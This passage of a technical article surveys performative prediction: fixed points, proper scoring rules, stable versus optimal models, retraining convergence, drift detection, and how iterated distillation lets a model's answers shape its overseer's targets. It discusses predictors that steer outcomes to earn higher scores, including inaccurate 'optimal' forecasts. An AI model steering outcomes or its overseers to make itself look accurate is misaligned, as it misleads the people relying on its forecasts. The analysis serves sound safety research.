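# Predictions that influence their own outcomes: fixed points, honest scoring and iterated distillation

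## When a prediction changes what it predicts

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it is about. The term also refers to the theory of learning and forecasting under such influence. Forecasting an eclipse has no effect on the moon, but a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a local bank may well affect the bank, because depositors read newspapers. Banks keep only part of their deposits in cash, so if enough readers withdraw their money because of the forecast, the bank fails, even if it would otherwise have stayed open.

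*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this case with an AI system as the newspaper's forecaster. The newspaper announces a probability p of a run. Readers react to p, so the true probability of a run depends on it. The response function f gives the true probability of the outcome, f(p), after the newspaper announces p. In the paper's example, announcing 30 percent would leave the bank with a true risk of about 25 percent, so announcing the forecast would make it slightly wrong.

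A fixed point is a prediction that is accurate once it has been announced, so that f(p) = p. The bank in the example has three, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The newspaper could print any of these figures and be right, and a check of its record over many similar banks would find no error. But the difference between 10 and 90 percent matters greatly to the depositors, and the state of the bank before publication does not determine which figure the newspaper should print.

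This problem does not arise with the eclipse. The astronomer's announcement does not affect the probability of an eclipse, so f is constant and its only fixed point is that probability. The slope of f, which is how much the true probability changes per unit change in the prediction, is zero.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling when announcing it moves the outcome closer to what was predicted, and self-defeating when announcing it moves the outcome further away. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, it sends drivers there, and the route fills up. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*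 (Palacio-Vera, 2023) attributes the difference to the people who react. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a jam.

A correct forecast can exist even when predicting an event makes it less likely. Suppose the probability of congestion on a route is 0.8 − 0.6p when the service announces p. A forecast of 0 makes the probability 0.8 and a forecast of 1 makes it 0.2, so both are badly wrong, but a forecast of 0.5 makes it exactly 0.5. If the reaction jumps at some threshold, however, a correct forecast may not exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 wave exceeds one half. In this stylized example, the wave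 occurs if and only if there is no distancing. Any forecast above one half therefore prevents the wave, and any other forecast makes it certain, so no forecast is correct.

Whether fixed points exist depends only on f, so the bank has its three even if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecaster steers when it compares the futures that different announcements would bring about and chooses an announcement for the sake of its future. An editor might print 10 percent to save the bank, and an owner who had bet against the bank's shares might prefer 90. A forecaster with no preference could also end up at either figure by starting from last month's number and correcting it after each error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a related distinction between learning, in which a model fits current conditions better, and steering, in which it moves the data to where a good fit is easier. Both reduce the model's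 error after deployment, so an auditor cannot tell from a low error figure alone which of them happened. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that systems that steer the world in this way place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers.

Accuracy can also hide mistakes. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions differ from other predictions with bad consequences because they turn out true, so nothing prompts anyone to correct them. Their main example is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported in 1968. The researchers gave pupils at an elementary school an intelligence test, passed it off as a test of who was about to "bloom", and gave teachers the names of about 20 percent of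 the children, whom they had picked at random. Eight months later the named children had gained significantly more IQ points than the rest, though King and Mertens point to later reviewers who caution against overstating the size of such effects. The forecasts had no basis, but checking them against the later test scores would have made them look accurate.

A prediction can also change the data used to train later predictions. When predictive policing software marks a district as a likely crime spot, the police send more patrols, and the patrols record more crime even if the amount of crime there hasn't changed. The next version of the software then learns from those records.

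### Paying for honest probabilities

A scoring rule can reward a forecaster for reporting honest probabilities. It is a formula that assigns a score based on the stated probabilities and the outcome. The expected score is the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its true probability. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) defines a rule as proper if reporting the true probabilities maximizes the expected score. A rule is strictly proper if only the true probabilities do so.

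Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the payment is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the true probability of an event is 0.7, an honest report earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of certainty earns 0.7, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

Two strictly proper scoring rules are very common. Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the forecaster assigns to the possible outcomes, and i is the outcome that occurs.

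- The logarithmic rule pays log pᵢ, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, this is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models, so a model that learns to predict text is already working under a scoring rule.
- The quadratic rule pays 2pᵢ minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. It ranks reports exactly as the Brier score does, which penalizes the squared distance between forecast and outcome.

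Take the quadratic rule and an event whose true probability is 0.7, and compare an honest report with an overconfident one.

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 | 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 | 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 − 0.82 = 0.98 | 0.2 − 0.82 = −0.62 | 0.7 × 0.98 − 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.50 |

The report of 0.9 scores higher than the honest report when the event happens and much lower when it does not. In general, reporting p when the true probability is q lowers the forecaster's expected score by 2(p − q)², here 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, and the reduction is zero only when p = q. The logarithmic rule also favors the honest report, which has an expected score of about −0.61 with natural logarithms, compared with about −0.76 for the report of 0.9.

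Such rules work because an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the true probability q, forms a bowl-shaped curve. For the quadratic rule, the curve is q² + (1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 1/2. If a forecaster reports p whatever the value of q, their expected score lies on the tangent to the curve at p. The curve touches this tangent at p and lies above it everywhere else, so a false report has a lower expected score than an honest one. For example, when q is 0.7, reporting 0.9 has an expected score of 0.50 under the quadratic rule, while reporting 0.7 has an expected score of 0.58. Every strictly proper rule has a bowl-shaped curve of this kind, and every such curve yields a strictly proper rule.

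The argument assumes that q stays fixed while the forecaster considers different values of p. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave an early characterization of these rules in 1956, stated this assumption explicitly. Boeken and colleagues quote his assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person who commissions the forecast "can influence the predicted event". They add that most later work on scoring rules has relied on the same assumption, usually without stating it.

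Suppose instead that the report can affect the event. A report of 0.9 would raise the event's probability from 0.7 to 0.9, while a report of 0.7 would leave it unchanged. Both reports would be accurate, but the first has an expected score of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and the second still has 0.58, so the forecaster expects to be paid more for making the event more predictable. In the bank example, if the newspaper prints the forecast, 10 percent and 90 percent both have an expected score of 0.82, even though one leaves the bank probably safe and the other leaves it probably ruined. The forecast of 60 percent has an expected score of 0.52.

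### Whether a correct public forecast can exist

Social scientists described this problem long before anyone trained a model. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the result. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", which he illustrated with a bank that collapses after a rumor that it is insolvent. King and Mertens quote his definition, in which a false view of a situation evokes new behavior that "makes the originally false conception come true".

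Merton's wording is narrower than the condition f(p) = p. He required the belief to be initially false, whereas a fixed point only has to be accurate once people have heard it. An accurate eclipse forecast is therefore a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues call every fixed point "self-fulfilling", whether or not the belief was initially false.

Merton's essay left open whether a forecaster who knows exactly how people will react to a forecast can still publish a true one. Two papers from 1954 addressed this question. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished a private prediction, which nobody acts on, from a public one, which people hear and may believe. In their model, as Palacio-Vera describes it, the price of a typical commodity depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and their expectations depend on the published forecast. The resulting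 price is therefore a function R of the forecast P, and a public prediction is correct if R(P) = P. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a P exists if R is bounded and continuous, meaning it has no jumps.

Suppose the price of grain will be 150 minus half the price that growers expect, because they plant more when they expect a higher price. Last year's price was 80, and without a forecast the growers expect 80 again, so the price will be 110. A forecaster who doesn't publish can correctly predict 110. If the forecaster publishes 110 and the growers believe it, they plant more and the price falls to 95. A published forecast of 100 would be correct, because the price will be 100 if the growers expect 100.

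Earlier writers had despaired over an infinite regress. After a forecast of 110 leads to a price of 95, the forecaster publishes 95, the growers plant less, the price rises to 102.5, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem concerns whether the equation R(P) = P has a solution, which a forecaster who knows R can find before publishing anything. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the theorem as a claim that a correct forecast is possible if the successive corrections settle down. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), eleven years after they published the theorem. If the growers reacted twice as strongly, so that the price was 200 minus the expected price, corrections starting at 110 would alternate between 110 and 90 forever, but a first forecast of 100 would still be correct.

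Herbert Simon's paper of the same year dealt with election polls. A published poll may draw voters to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (the underdog effect). Let p be the share of the vote that the pollster announces for one candidate and f(p) the share that she then receives. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The difference f(p) − p is therefore at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If f has no jumps, the difference must be exactly zero for some p from 0 to 1, and a poll that announces this share will be correct after its publication. Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once. Simon's version is simpler but less general than Grunberg and Modigliani's. The idea had reached Simon through the economist Friedrich Hayek, according to *Revisiting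 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

The two papers showed that influence alone does not make correct public prediction impossible, but they did not provide a method for making a correct prediction. Palacio-Vera observes that to find the right figure, the forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the grain example, if growers gave half the weight to the forecast and half to last year's price, the correct figure would be 104 instead of 100. A forecaster who misjudged how much the growers trusted the forecast would get the figure wrong, even with perfect knowledge of the market.

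The theorem also requires continuity, which the social-distancing case violates. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think that social reactions jump so often that the theorem rarely applies. Separately, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. And where several fixed points exist, as with the bank, the proofs do not single one out. This mattered little to an economist in 1954 who wanted to show that forecasting was possible at all, but it matters more to someone training a predictor, because the trained predictor will make one particular prediction.

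### A model whose target reads its answers

One family of training schemes in AI safety deliberately builds in this influence. In these schemes, a model learns to imitate the answers of an overseer, which can be a person or a system. If the overseer works alone, the answers depend on the question and the overseer's judgment, and the model, like the astronomer, doesn't influence what it predicts.

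Amplification means letting the overseer consult the current model while answering. A human overseer might split a hard question into parts, ask the model about each part and combine the answers. The hope is that the human and the model together answer better than either would alone.

Distillation trains a new model to imitate the amplified overseer, so that the new model gives in one step the kind of answer that the person and the old model needed many steps to reach together. In iterated distillation, the overseer then consults the new model and the cycle repeats.

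HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an ideal in which a person answers questions with access to a machine that perfectly imitates that same person with the same access. Nobody can build it, but it is the scheme's target. Its definition has the form of a fixed point, since the machine's answers must match those of a person who has read them.

The imitating model predicts what the overseer will answer. Under amplification, the overseer reads a model's output before answering, so the output can influence the answer, just as the newspaper's figure could influence the run. Suppose the overseer asks the model whether a contract clause is enforceable and adopts its verdict. Then "yes" and "no" would both be accurate predictions of the overseer's answer. If the overseer reads the verdict but ignores it, only one prediction is accurate. Most real overseers will be somewhere in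 between. In iterated distillation, the overseer usually reads the output of the previous version of the model, so the influence passes from one round of training to the next. If the overseer adopts a wrong verdict in one round, it is recorded as the correct answer in the next round's training data.

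## Modelling the loop and finding its fixed points

To model a prediction loop, a designer specifies what the predictor announces, who can react to it, and which outcome determines the score. In the simplest case, the announcement is one probability, p, and the response function f represents everything that happens between the announcement and the outcome.

As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, f can account for other influences on the outcome by averaging over them. For example, a bank's risk of a run may also depend on whether a large borrower defaults that week. Suppose that one week in eight has such a default, and that after a forecast of 30 percent, the probability of a run is 20 percent in an ordinary week and 60 percent in a week with a default. Then f(0.3) = 7/8 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.25.

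The designer has to assume that f stays the same over time. If readers stop believing the newspaper, the same announcement has a different effect and the old f no longer applies.

If we plot f(p) against p, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal, on which the true probability equals the forecast.

### Existence and uniqueness

Simon showed, in his argument about election polls, that a continuous f has a fixed point when there are two outcomes. With three or more, a forecast is a list of probabilities that sum to 1, so there is no single difference f(p) − p whose sign we can follow. But by Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. Such a set includes its boundary, has finite extent, and contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible forecasts over any finite number of outcomes form such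 a set, so a continuous f always has at least one fixed point.

The case of three outcomes, say no run, a partial run and a full run, shows why. Each forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in one outcome. We label each point with an outcome that has a positive probability in the forecast and whose probability does not rise when people react. Such an outcome always exists, because the positive probabilities already sum to 1 and so can't all rise. If we cut the triangle into many small ones, a counting result called Sperner's lemma guarantees that some small triangle has three differently labeled corners. As the cuts get finer, such triangles close in on a single forecast. If f has no jumps, none of the three probabilities rises at that forecast. Since they still sum to 1, none of them falls either, so the forecast is a fixed point.

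Banach's fixed-point theorem establishes how many fixed points there are and how to find them, which Brouwer's theorem does not, but it requires a stronger condition. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L such that two forecasts a distance d apart always lead to true probabilities at most L × d apart. For a single probability, L is the steepest slope of f, whether up or down. If L is below 1, f has exactly one fixed point. It cannot have two, because f would leave both where they are, whereas an f with L below 1 brings any two points closer together.

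Repeated correction then converges to the fixed point. In the traffic example, where the probability of congestion is 0.8 − 0.6p, the slope is −0.6. Suppose the service first announces 0 and afterwards always announces the frequency it last observed. Its next forecasts are 0.8, 0.32, 0.608 and 0.435, and each correction removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to the fixed point at 0.5.

A unique fixed point can also exist when L is 1 or more. When the price of grain was 200 minus the expected price, the slope was −1 and the corrections alternated forever, but 100 was still the only correct forecast. A continuous f that only falls as p rises meets the diagonal exactly once, however steep it is. Several fixed points require a strong self-fulfilling response, because between any two of them the true probability rises by as much as the forecast, an average slope of 1.

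### The bank run worked through

For the bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues use the response function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is correct only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, where the product on the right is zero. At any other p, a run is more likely than announced if f(p) − p is positive and less likely if it is negative.

| Announced p | True probability f(p) | f(p) − p |
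|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | +0.081 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | +0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | +0.021 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

An auditor who had only these six measurements and knew that f has no jumps could infer at least three fixed points from the three sign changes. There could be more between the measured forecasts. A curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it crosses it an odd number of times, so an auditor who has found two crossings should look for a third.

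The errors between the fixed points are small. If a newspaper always announced 75 percent, the true risk would be 77.2 percent, and the newspaper would need records from about 1,500 comparable banks before the discrepancy reached two standard errors. So forecasts across a wide range can look accurate in practice without being fixed points.

The slope of f is −0.035 + 4.8p − 4.5p². It is slightly negative at p = 0, so f is not quite monotonic, although Oesterheld and colleagues describe it that way. This doesn't affect the fixed points. The slope is 0.4 at the 10 percent fixed point, 1.225 at 60 percent and 0.64 at 90 percent. It exceeds 1 from p = 0.3 to about 0.77, so Banach's theorem does not apply. Near 60 percent the response magnifies errors, so a forecast of 61 percent produces a risk of 61.2 percent. Near 10 percent it shrinks them, so a forecast of 11 percent produces a risk of 10.4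 percent. These slopes help determine which fixed point a training method reaches.

A weaker reaction would leave only one fixed point. If the true risk were the average of f(p) and a constant 20 percent, the steepest slope would fall from about 1.25 to 0.62, and the fixed point would be at about 17 percent.

### From one forecast to a trained model

Most trained predictors output more than one number. A credit model, for example, predicts a default risk for every applicant, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) extended the analysis to such models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later wrote the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*.

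When a bank, for example, deploys the model with parameters θ, the data that then appears has distribution D(θ). The function D, called the distribution map, replaces f. In lending, D(θ) includes two effects. A high predicted risk can lead to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, and applicants may rearrange their finances to get a better score.

The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the error of model θ on a data point z. The performative risk PR(θ) is the average loss of model θ on data from D(θ). Changing θ therefore changes the model and the data together. To separate the two, let DPR(θ′, θ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model θ′ brings about. PR(θ) is then DPR(θ, θ), and the two central definitions are:

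- A model θ is performatively stable if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, φ) for every model φ. No other model fits the data from θ better, so retraining on those data returns θ.
- A model θ is performatively optimal if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(φ, φ) for every model φ. No other model has a lower loss on the data that it would itself bring about.

The single forecast is a special case. If the newspaper announces p, runs occur with frequency f(p), and a strictly proper scoring rule makes f(p) the best fit to the resulting data. A forecast is therefore stable exactly when f(p) = p.

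Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the two definitions differ. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Under squared error, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the results for μ = ε = 0.2. Its first row shows a model fitted before deployment, when the coin had only its own bias.

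| Model | θ | Predicted heads when X = +1 | True probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though it overstates the probability by almost seven percentage points. Its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the error increases it.

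Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. An auditor can use the data from one deployment to test whether another model would have fitted them better. To show that a model is optimal, the auditor would have to know what data every alternative model would have produced.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Repeated retraining starts with a model θ₀, fits θ₁ to the data that results from deploying θ₀, deploys θ₁ and continues in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions on three quantities under which the sequence of models converges.

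- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the earth mover's distance between their data distributions is at most εd. This distance treats each distribution as a heap of earth and measures the least work, as mass times distance, that turns one heap into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how abruptly the gradient of the loss changes. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it changes by at most β per unit of movement in either the parameters or the data.
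- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward. As the parameters move away from the best fit, the gradient grows by at least γ per unit of distance.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

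The factor comes from tracing how a change in the deployed model affects the next one. If the deployed model moves by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. The gradient at the old best fit was zero, but with the new data it can be as large as βεd. Since the gradient changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the best fit moves by at most βεd/γ to bring it back to zero. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two deployed models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, Banach's theorem guarantees that there is a unique stable model and that repeated retraining converges to it.

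Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the outcome is always 1 + εθ, and the loss is squared error. Then β = γ, and each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to the stable value 2. With ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable value exists. With ε = 2, there is a stable value at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps moving further from it.

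The other assumptions matter too. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, with no curvature. If the current θ is slightly positive, the line slopes up and retraining moves θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, so the line slopes down and retraining moves θ to 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, although θ = 0 is stable. Perdomo and colleagues construct a similar cycle for a loss that has curvature but also a kink.

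A stable model exists if the parameters range over a closed, bounded and convex set, the loss is convex and continuous, and the distribution map has finite sensitivity. Retraining may still fail to find it. If the distribution jumps as the parameters change, there may be no stable model. For example, when the outcome is 1 for θ below ½ and 0 otherwise, as in the social-distancing case, retraining alternates between 0 and 1. An optimal model still exists. With squared error it is θ = ½, which never matches the outcome but has the lowest possible loss, ¼.

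Real training has finite data and often stops short of the exact best fit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a single gradient step per deployment also converges, but under a stricter limit on ε, which is γ/(β + γ) for very small steps. They leave open whether the stricter limit is necessary. With finite samples, they prove only that full retraining brings the model near the stable point, provided ε < γ/(2β). The number of samples required grows steeply with the number of features. With ten-dimensional data, halving the permitted distance from the stable point multiplies the samples required per round by about a thousand.

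They also simulated loan applicants from 18,357 records in a public credit data set. Applicants could change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and shifted each one in proportion to the model's weight on it. Repeated retraining of a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and failed to converge when they reacted strongly. The single-step version also converged at small values of ε, even though none of the tested values met its theoretical condition. A loop that violates the conditions may therefore still converge. The researchers chose the formula for the applicants' reaction, so the simulation is not evidence of how strongly real applicants react.

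### The distance between stable and optimal models

If, in addition, moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L_z, then every stable model lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimal one. Stable and optimal models are therefore close when the model's influence on the data is weak (small ε) or the loss is sharply curved (large γ).

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least γd²/2, because the stable model is the best fit there and the loss curves upward from it. Deploying the optimal model changes the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most L_zεd. This reduction must make up for the higher loss, since the optimal model can't be worse overall. So γd²/2 is at most L_zεd, and dividing by d gives d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

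When a loss is convex but lacks the curvature needed for retraining to converge, Perdomo and colleagues add that curvature with a penalty for moving away from the initial parameters. Retraining then converges, but to a model that is stable under the modified loss. If ε is below 1, they can choose the penalty so that this model's performative risk exceeds the minimum by on the order of √ε/(1 − ε).

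When predictions strongly influence outcomes, the bound allows a large distance between a stable model and an optimal one, so the stable model may be a poor substitute. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), reports that the two can be far apart even for simple distribution maps. Searching directly for an optimal model is harder, because the performative risk can curve downward even when the loss curves upward everywhere, and following the slope downhill may then lead to the wrong end of the range.

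Getting close to the optimum may not be the right goal for someone who wants accurate answers, because an optimal forecast can be inaccurate, as in the coin example. How inaccurate it can be depends on both the scoring rule and the forecast's influence on the outcome.

### Neural networks and other extensions

The theorem on retraining does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters, though it is usually convex in the predictions. For example, squared error is a parabola in the predicted value, no matter how complicated the network that computes that value.

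*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) uses this fact to prove convergence without requiring the loss to be convex in the parameters. It lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which is more realistic because a loan applicant reacts to a refusal, not to the network's weights. The result replaces the factor εβ/γ with √(Cε) × M/γ, where γ and M are the curvature and steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction. C limits how much rarer any kind of input can become through deployment, and ε measures how much the data change when the predictions change. If the new factor is below 1 and the possible prediction functions form a convex set, retraining converges to a unique prediction function, although different parameters may produce it.

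The functions a given network can represent usually do not form a convex set. For squared error, the theorem then guarantees convergence to a neighborhood of the stable predictions if the factor is below 1/2. This neighborhood is smaller when the network can approximate the ideal predictions more closely.

Moving to predictions requires a stricter measure of how much the data change. Mofakhami and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, which compares how common each data point is before and after the change. It becomes infinite if deployment produces data of a kind that did not occur before, so the theorem does not apply to such cases. The theorem would not hold with the more permissive earth mover's distance, as they show with an example in which retraining alternates between two models however small ε is. The data move only a short way in this example, but the predictions vary so steeply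 with the input that they still change greatly.

In their test case, each rejected applicant reapplies with someone else's features. The probability of rejection is the predicted risk plus a constant δ. The guarantee for networks requires δ to exceed two thirds, so every applicant has more than a two-thirds chance of rejection whatever the model predicts. The guarantee therefore covers only cases where the model has limited influence. In simulations with the same kind of credit data, a small two-layer network settled for both δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, as the theory predicts. The theorem also assumes that each round of training finds the best possible fit, which ordinary training of a large network does not guarantee.

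Kehrenberg and colleagues list several other results since 2020. For smooth losses that are not convex, training in small steps reaches models that are approximately stable, meaning that the gradient on their own data is small, though they may not be the best fit to that data. Other researchers have shown that updating after every observation can converge to a stable model, whether the new version goes into use immediately or only after a batch of observations.

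Other results drop the assumption that the data depend only on the latest model. Applicants may need years to adapt to a lending rule, so today's applicants also reflect earlier rules. In this stateful setting, the next distribution depends on both the current model and the current distribution, and a stable pair is a model and a distribution that no longer change each other. Retraining still converges if the joint influence is weak enough. The upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models grows to 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)).

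When several institutions train models on a population that reacts to all of them, the models are stable if no institution would change its own model given the data that results from all of them together. Under the usual smoothness and convexity assumptions, such an equilibrium exists and retraining finds it. In other settings with several institutions, the models can change chaotically.

### Estimating the influence from data

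All these conditions depend on how strongly predictions influence outcomes. A designer rarely knows this in advance and may not be able to estimate it from a single deployed model's data. Suppose a school gives extra lessons to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is low, and the model always gives low predictions to pupils with poor grades. The school then has no records of such pupils receiving high predictions, so it can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the grades. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this a lack of coverage.

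Varying the predictions on purpose solves the problem. Suppose a researcher takes a large number of comparable banks that respond according to the function f above, and announces 40 percent for a random half of them and 60 percent for the rest. Runs will follow at about 35.5 percent of the banks in the first group and 60 percent in the second, which gives a slope of 0.245/0.2, or about 1.2. With 400 banks in each group, the standard error of the slope is about 0.17, too large to distinguish it from 1. With 2,500 in each group, it is about 0.07. Announcing 10 and 90 percent would require fewer banks for the same precision, but the average slope over that range is exactly 1, which would hide the steep part in the middle.

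The same difficulty affects estimates of the sensitivity ε, which is an upper limit over all pairs of models. Dividing the distance between two observed data distributions by the distance between the models that produced them gives a lower bound on ε, apart from sampling error. An auditor can therefore show from a few deployments that the condition ε < γ/β fails, but can't confirm that it holds without further assumptions about the distribution map.

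A designer can supply such assumptions by choosing a family of possible distribution maps and fitting it to data from several deployed models. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a procedure in which the designer deploys randomly chosen models, estimates the map from the results, and searches for the model that is optimal under the estimated map. More data reduce the statistical error of this estimate, but they don't help if no map in the family resembles the real one. In a more cautious variant, the designer considers all maps within a certain distance of the estimate and chooses the model that performs best under the worst of them.

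Modelling is simpler when a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns and leaves everyone's features unchanged. With two possible predictions and two possible outcomes, the designer then needs only two probabilities for each kind of person, the chance of a given outcome after each prediction. Schools with enough resources for every pupil who needs help come close to meeting this condition. A navigation service does not, because a driver's travel time depends on what the service told everyone else.

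Changes between past rounds of retraining can also help show whether the loop is converging. In the traffic example, the forecast changes by 0.8, then −0.48, then 0.288, so each change is the previous one multiplied by the slope, −0.6. For larger models, by the theorem, each change should be at most εβ/γ times as large as the one before. Changes that fail to shrink are therefore a warning sign, but noise or unrelated changes in the world may also cause them.

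*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, CheckerBoard, for separating drift caused by the predictions, called performative drift, from all other drift. CheckerBoard temporarily replaces the model's predictions. It divides the range of one feature into regions, predicts class 1 in some and class 0 in the others, and swaps the two after a set number of cases. If predictions attract more cases of the kind they favor, the share of those cases should grow until the swap and then stop growing. There is no reason to expect drift from other causes to follow the swaps. A statistical test compares the changes in each class under correct and incorrect predictions.

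In simulations with 100,000 cases each, detection improved with the strength of the influence and with the time between swaps. When predictions made the predicted cases rarer, the method detected a moderate influence in half of the runs and an influence ten times as strong in all of them. It also raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs with no influence, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this promising, but at the test's significance level, the rate should be only about 1 percent.

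ADWIN, a conventional drift detector that monitors the incoming data, found the performative drift caused by a simple classifier, often more reliably than CheckerBoard did. However, it cannot distinguish this drift from other kinds. DDM, another conventional detector, monitors the model's error rate. It found nothing because the feedback did not increase the error and in some cases reduced it.

CheckerBoard became less reliable when the deployed model handled some of the cases. A model that influences its data may already have brought the distribution to a stable state, leaving no drift to detect. An auditor who arrives after that can therefore find stable data and an accurate model even if the influence is strong.

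The method also requires deliberately giving wrong predictions to part of the population, which may be unacceptable in lending or medicine. It failed on a credit-card data set in which only 0.17 percent of cases belonged to one class, and it works poorly when other sudden changes occur more often than the swaps. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known performative drift, so they added artificial feedback to existing data sets. Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise know of no data set that records how a real population responded to a series of different deployed models. Among other reasons, they note that each deployment reveals the response to only one model, people can take years to react, and some of the necessary experiments would be expensive or unethical.

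## Which answer a training method selects

Two newspapers with the same readers and the same scoring rule can end up with forecasters that announce very different risks of a bank run if their training methods turn scores into changes in the model differently. Some methods only fit the forecast to the outcome that occurred, and any point where they settle is a fixed point. Others also give the model credit for making an outcome more likely. These methods move towards the performative optimum, which may be inaccurate.

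### Two gradients of one score

A model might have a single adjustable number, the announced probability p. The newspaper prints p, then records y = 1 if a run follows and y = 0 if not. A gradient update then moves p slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. Under the quadratic rule, the slope of the score with respect to p is 4(y − p), so the update raises p after a run and lowers it otherwise. Averaged over the outcomes that follow an announcement of p, the slope is 4(f(p) − p), which is zero exactly when p is a fixed point.

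This calculation treats y as a fixed number, although a different p would have changed the chance of a run. Such an update uses a stop-gradient, named after a command in machine-learning software that treats a quantity as a constant when the program computes slopes. Treutlein and Hudson, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, analyze such updates in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

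To include the influence, we start from the expected score after an announcement of p. If S(p, 1) is the score when a run occurs and S(p, 0) the score when it doesn't, the expected score is f(p)S(p, 1) + (1 − f(p))S(p, 0). Both the scores and their weights depend on p, and the product rule separates the two effects:

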